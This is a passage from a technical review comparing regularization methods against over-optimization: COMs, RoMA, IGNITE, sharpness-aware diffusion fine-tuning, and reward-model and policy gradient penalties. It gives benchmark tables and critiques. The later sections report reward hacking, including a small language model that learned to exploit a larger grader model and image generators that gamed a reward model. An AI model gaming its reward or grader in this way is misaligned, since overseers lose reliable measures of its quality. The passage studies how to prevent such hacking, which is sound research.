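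A small example shows how COMs and RoMA differ. Suppose a model follows y = x between 0 and 1 and has slope s beyond 1, and an ascent ends at x = 6, where the score is 1 + 5s. The COMs term keeps falling as s drops from 1 to 0 and below, so it can turn a rising trend into a falling one. RoMA's gradient term is |s|, which penalizes steepness in either direction and is smallest at s = 0, so it can only flatten the trend.

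Once s is negative, ascent from the data stops at x = 1 and COMs no longer lowers the scores beyond it. The method has no direct effect on scores at points that ascent never reached. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* that the end points of ascent cover only a local part of the region outside the data. COMs partly avoids this by using the same number of steps in the final search as in training.

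A tight slope bound could interfere with COMs, because it also limits how low the model can score designs near each training design. If a design scores 1 and a neighbor at distance 1 has a true value of −5, a model with L = 1 can't score the neighbor below 0. *Conservative Objective Models* accordingly assumes in its theoretical analysis that the model may be sufficiently steeper than the true objective. Under this and other assumptions, with a large enough α, the model's average score at the points where the ascents end is no higher than the average true value there. The paper also argues that smoothing may not help when the true objective is not smooth.

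### Results on design benchmarks

Both methods use offline design problems from Design-Bench. Each method proposes 128 designs, which the benchmark scores. The median score reflects a typical design better than the best score, which can be high even when many of the designs fail. *Conservative Objective Models* reports these normalized medians, averaged over eight runs.

| Task | Best training design | Plain ascent, median | COMs, median |
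|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (robot body) | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty (robot body) | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Hopper (robot controller) | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| TF Bind 8 (DNA sequence) | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| UTR (DNA sequence) | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.608 |

On the three robot tasks, plain ascent produced designs far worse than the best one in the data, and COMs prevented much of the damage. On Superconductor and TF Bind 8, plain ascent's typical design beat every training design. COMs kept part of that gain on TF Bind 8 but lost all of it on Superconductor. When each method was scored by the best of its 128 designs, COMs averaged 0.985 over seven tasks and plain ascent averaged 0.750.

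Plain ascent could also do well if the experimenters chose the right number of steps by hand, but its designs soon got worse with more steps. COMs was much less sensitive to the number of steps, which is a practical advantage because in a real design problem nobody can see the true objective while choosing when to stop.

Yu and colleagues compared all three methods on six tasks, using the best of 128 designs and averaging over 16 runs. The scores are in each task's own units, except in the last row.

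| Task | Best training design | Plain ascent | COMs | RoMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent protein | 3.152 | 2.894 | 3.305 | 3.357 |
| Molecule | 6.558 | 6.636 | 6.876 | 6.890 |
| Superconductor | 73.9 | 89.6 | 110.0 | 103.9 |
| Hopper | 1,361.6 | 1,050.8 | 2,395.7 | 2,466.5 |
| Ant | 108.5 | 399.9 | 378.8 | 468.5 |
| D'Kitty | 215.9 | 390.7 | 341.4 | 384.3 |
| Normalized average | 1.000 | 1.237 | 1.589 | 1.705 |

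RoMA has the highest average, but its lead over COMs on Hopper is much smaller than the standard deviation across runs (359 for RoMA and 562 for COMs). Its clearest advantage is on Ant.

RoMA's success is weak evidence for flattening in particular, because the method includes several other restraints. In a test on Hopper, Yu and colleagues removed the gradient term but kept the term that holds the score steady, and the method scored 2,082, still about twice plain ascent's score. With only the gradient term, it scored 2,183. Both scores are within about one standard deviation of the full method's 2,467.

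The search method may explain part of the gain. RoMA moves its designs with Adam, whose steps barely change when all slopes are scaled by the same factor. Its initial step size is 0.002 or 0.003, so a coordinate can move by only about 0.9 in 300 steps. The steps also shrink as the predicted score rises and reach zero once the score is Nσ above its starting value, where σ is the standard deviation of the training results and N is at least 4. If the slope is a constant s, that happens at distance Nσ/s, so this rule alone would let the search go farther on a flatter model.

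The 2025 comparison by Dao and colleagues is less favorable to RoMA. On Ant, the best design from COMs scored 0.897, compared with 0.569 for RoMA and 0.303 for plain ascent. COMs ranked fourth of 11 methods on that task and RoMA seventh. On two DNA tasks, plain ascent scored highest of the three, with 0.980 on TF Bind 8 and 0.651 on TF Bind 10. COMs scored 0.955 and 0.645, and RoMA scored 0.665 and 0.550.

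Differences between versions of the benchmark probably explain some of this reversal. The version of Ant that Yu and colleagues used had 12,300 training designs, and plain ascent easily beat the best of them. The version that *Conservative Objective Models* used had 25,009, and plain ascent's best design scored 0.293, about half the best training design's score. Dao and colleagues also left Hopper out of their main comparison because earlier work had found its evaluations noisy and inaccurate, although both methods make some of their largest gains on it.

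COMs has therefore held up better than RoMA, at least on Ant. This is consistent with the idea that the direction of growth matters more than its steepness, but the methods differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be a clean test. On the DNA tasks, neither method improved on plain ascent.

### Parameter gradients and weight decay on fixed models

Dao and colleagues propose a penalty of their own, IGNITE, which limits how much a model's average prediction can change when its parameters change slightly. For a parameter change of length at most ρ, this is roughly

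ρ × ‖gradient of the average prediction with respect to the parameters‖.

IGNITE trains the model while aiming to keep this quantity below 0.1, with ρ = 0.05. The justification assumes that some parameter setting reproduces the true objective exactly. If that setting is close to the trained one, and predictions barely change between them, the trained model must be nearly right. This argument doesn't hold if the nearest correct setting is far away, or if the network can't represent the true objective.

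Like the parameter-gradient penalties discussed earlier, IGNITE doesn't limit the model's slope with respect to its inputs. For the linear model f(x) = wx + c, IGNITE's penalty doesn't depend on the slope w.

Dao and colleagues added IGNITE to 11 design methods on four tasks. The best design's score rose in 35 of the 44 cases, stayed the same in five and fell in four. The average improvement was 1.9 percentage points and the largest was 9.6. Many of the changes are smaller than the variation between runs. For COMs, the changes were +0.4, +0.3, −0.3 and −0.7 points, with standard deviations of 1 to 5 points. On TF Bind 10, IGNITE reduced the sharpness measure on designs found by plain ascent from 1.07 to 0.63, but the best design's score rose only from 0.651 to 0.653.

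The same experiments include a rare test of weight decay on a frozen model. Dao and colleagues replaced IGNITE with an L2 penalty on the weights and ran plain gradient ascent again. The best design's score changed by +1.1 points on Ant, −0.7 on D'Kitty, +0.2 on TF Bind 8 and −0.4 on TF Bind 10. Even with the penalty, plain ascent on Ant scored about 0.31, below the best training design at 0.565. Weight decay helped REINFORCE more, raising its scores by 0.1 to 4.2 points. REINFORCE learns a distribution of designs instead of following the model's gradient. These results agree with the earlier derivations, in which weight decay makes the score less steep but rarely changes where it is highest.

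### Flattening a reward for images

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. Developers can fine-tune it by passing the gradient of an image reward model back through those steps, so the generator follows the reward's slope directly. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare the results with the adversarial samples described earlier. Their remedy leaves the reward model r as it is and optimizes a flattened version of it:

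r_flat(x) = min of r(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

An image gets a high flattened reward only if all its close neighbors also score highly. Finding the exact minimum would be slow, so the method takes a single step of length ρ in the direction in which the reward falls fastest:

r_flat(x) ≈ r(x − ρ·∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖).

The paper measures sharpness as r(x) − r_flat(x), averaged over images. Where the reward is locally linear, this difference equals ρ × ‖∇r(x)‖, so the method is closely related to a gradient penalty at the generated images.

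Flattening removes narrow spikes but hardly affects a long, steady rise. If the reward rises from 0 to 5 and back to 0 within a distance of 0.01 on each side, the exact flattened reward with ρ = 0.01 is 0 at the peak. By contrast, Network A from the earlier sections scores 10 at x = 10, and its flattened version scores 9.99 there, still the highest score in the domain. Where the reward is linear, flattening only subtracts a constant, so the gradient is unchanged and the optimizer takes the same steps.

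Kim and Sim use small neighborhoods, with ρ = 0.01. If ρ is the Euclidean length over a 512 by 512 color image with values between 0 and 1, a typical value in the image changes by about 0.00001, roughly 1/350 of one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

Kim and Sim tested whether sharpness correlates with reward hacking by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, to score higher on HPSv2, a reward model trained on human choices between images. During training they tracked sharpness and the scores from two other reward models, PickScore and ImageReward, which stood in for human preference. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward.

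Sharper rewards went with worse images by the substitute scores, but these correlations don't show that sharpness caused the decline. The measurements come from fine-tuning with a single reward model, and two quantities that both drift as training continues will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Kim and Sim also chose the one-step version of the sharpness measure because it correlated most strongly. PickScore and ImageReward are learned models too, so they may share some of HPSv2's errors.

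The main results are more informative because they compare fine-tuning with and without flattening. The full method also perturbs the generator's weights in the direction that lowers the reward most. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPSv2 test prompts, using four existing fine-tuning methods. Each pair gives the result without flattening, then with it.

| Fine-tuning method | HPSv2.1 (optimized) | PickScore | ImageReward |
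|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.903 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 1.452 |

(The last figure is doubtful, because the paper's text and its ablation both give 0.903.)

AlignProp shows the clearest sign of reward hacking. Without flattening, it raised the optimized score but lowered PickScore below the original model's. With flattening, every score rose. The gains from flattening were smaller for ReFL and DRTune, which already improved all three scores without it.

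In all four cases, flattening also raised the score that the generator was optimizing. If flattening worked only by keeping the generator from exploiting the reward model, that score should have risen less. Flattening therefore seems to make the optimization itself more effective, perhaps by giving the generator less noisy gradients, which is a different benefit from keeping the optimum near the data.

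The ablations test the two kinds of perturbation separately. For AlignProp, PickScore rose from 20.35 to 21.22 with only the images perturbed, to 21.43 with only the generator's weights perturbed, and to 21.53 with both. The unflattened baseline differs slightly from the one in the main results. So weight perturbation, which doesn't limit the reward's slope over images, helped at least as much as image perturbation. For DRTune, either perturbation alone lowered PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83, although Kim and Sim write that each one improves all the metrics.

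They also used FID to measure how far fine-tuning moved the generator from the original model (lower means more alike). Flattening reduced FID from 76.4 to 48.7 for ReFL but increased it slightly for DRTune, from 88.8 to 92.9, so flattening doesn't reliably keep a generator closer to the original model.

Flattening also improved the average scores on newer generators. On Stable Diffusion 3, DRTune lowered PickScore from 22.40 to 22.33. With flattening it was 22.41, a negligible gain over the original model. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images, but they describe this study as too small for definitive conclusions.

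### Controlling the scores of language reward models

Research on language reward models has mostly tried other kinds of restraint. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, start from the formula for the score, which is the product of the final hidden state h and the weights w of the output layer:

r = ‖w‖ × ‖h‖ × cos ψ,

where ψ is the angle between them. In their experiments, ‖w‖ stayed near 1 throughout training, while the difference between the hidden states of chosen and rejected answers kept growing. They attribute over-optimization mainly to the resulting spread in ‖h‖. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

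λ × (average score in the batch)².

Models trained with this penalty had much less varied hidden-state norms, including on prompts and answers unlike the training data.

However, the formula does not obviously limit extreme scores. A batch with scores of 100 and −100 has a penalty of zero, as does one with scores of 1 and −1. Over many random batches, the penalty discourages differences in average score between pairs of answers, but it never restricts the gap within a pair. Hong and colleagues say its gradient is proportional to each answer's own score. That would be true if the penalty applied to the individual squared scores, but the gradient of the penalty as written is proportional to the batch average and is the same for every answer.

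The experiments are well suited to studying over-optimization. Hong and colleagues used a large reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained smaller models on its preferences. They then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a 3-billion-parameter reward model for five passes over the prompts. In the second half of training, the true reward stagnated with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the sum-to-zero penalty.

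A larger experiment used 8-billion-parameter reward models and had no known true reward. Fine-tuning with the penalized reward model produced answers 39% shorter on average than fine-tuning with an ordinary one. The fine-tuned model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges answers, rose from 8.41% to 9.02%. On RM-Bench, the reward model's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 52.1% on hard pairs and fell from 88.4% to 85.0% on easy pairs, while its overall accuracy was almost unchanged.

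The penalty depends on the level of the scores, not on how fast they change with the input, so these results don't test a slope bound. A reward model could become ten times steeper within every pair without changing the penalty. Smaller hidden-state norms would lower the limit on the score, but that limit doesn't determine where the maximum is, as the earlier example with a final normalization layer showed.

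### Regularizing the policy instead

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* leaves the reward model alone and changes how the policy learns. If J is the policy's average reward and φ its parameters, training maximizes

J(φ) − γ·‖∇J(φ)‖².

This favors flat optima, which the paper connects to accurate rewards by way of a slope bound on the true reward. If the true reward has slope at most L, two answers at distance δ or less can differ by at most Lδ points. If the reward model separates them by more than K points, with K above Lδ, it must be wrong about at least one of them. The paper proves that the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss then exceeds the true reward's by at least

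2·(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × P,

where P is the probability that the policy produces such a pair. With L = 1, δ = 1, K = 3 and P = 10%, the excess loss is at least about 0.01.

The theorem can rule out certain steep rewards but can't confirm that a gentle one is correct. If the true reward has slope at most 1, network A never separates two inputs by more than the true reward could, so the bound reveals no error in it even if the true reward collapses beyond the data. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't show whether the method avoids flat but incorrect regions. The link between parameters and answers also assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise and a meaningful distance between actions, which is hard to define for text.

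The paper reports that the method did better than a KL penalty in experiments, with a higher win rate in RLHF, as judged by a GPT model, and less exploitation of an AI judge on mathematics problems. In one example, a model with half a billion parameters learned to exploit a larger model that graded its answers, even though the grader was given the correct solutions. The policy's gradient grew sharply just as the true reward collapsed, and regularizing the gradient prevented the collapse. The paper also finds that periodically resetting the reference model in the KL penalty leads to flatter optima with more accurate rewards.

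This is good evidence that the policy's gradient can be a warning sign of reward hacking, but we can learn little from it about the reward model's slope. The policy gradient depends on how much the scores of sampled answers differ from their average. If a policy always gives the same high-scoring nonsense, all its samples have the same score and the gradient is zero, however steep the reward model is around that answer. The method also works when the reward comes from a fixed rule or a grader's written verdict, which may have no slope over inputs to limit.

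### The missing test for language models

None of these studies trains a language reward model with a limit on its slope with respect to the input and then optimizes a policy hard against it. The design and image experiments measure the effect of smoothing under optimization, but their inputs are mostly continuous, while text changes one token at a time. The transformer experiments by Newhouse and colleagues enforce slope bounds, but on models that predict text rather than reward models.

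Hong and colleagues' setup would be a good starting point for such a test because it provides a stand-in for the true reward. Experimenters could train several reward models on the same comparisons, each with a different slope limit, and optimize a policy against each one. They would need to compare the policies at equal KL divergence from the reference model, since a tighter slope limit can otherwise look helpful just by shrinking the scores. They would also need to run the optimization without a KL penalty and check whether the highest-scoring answers still resemble the training data.
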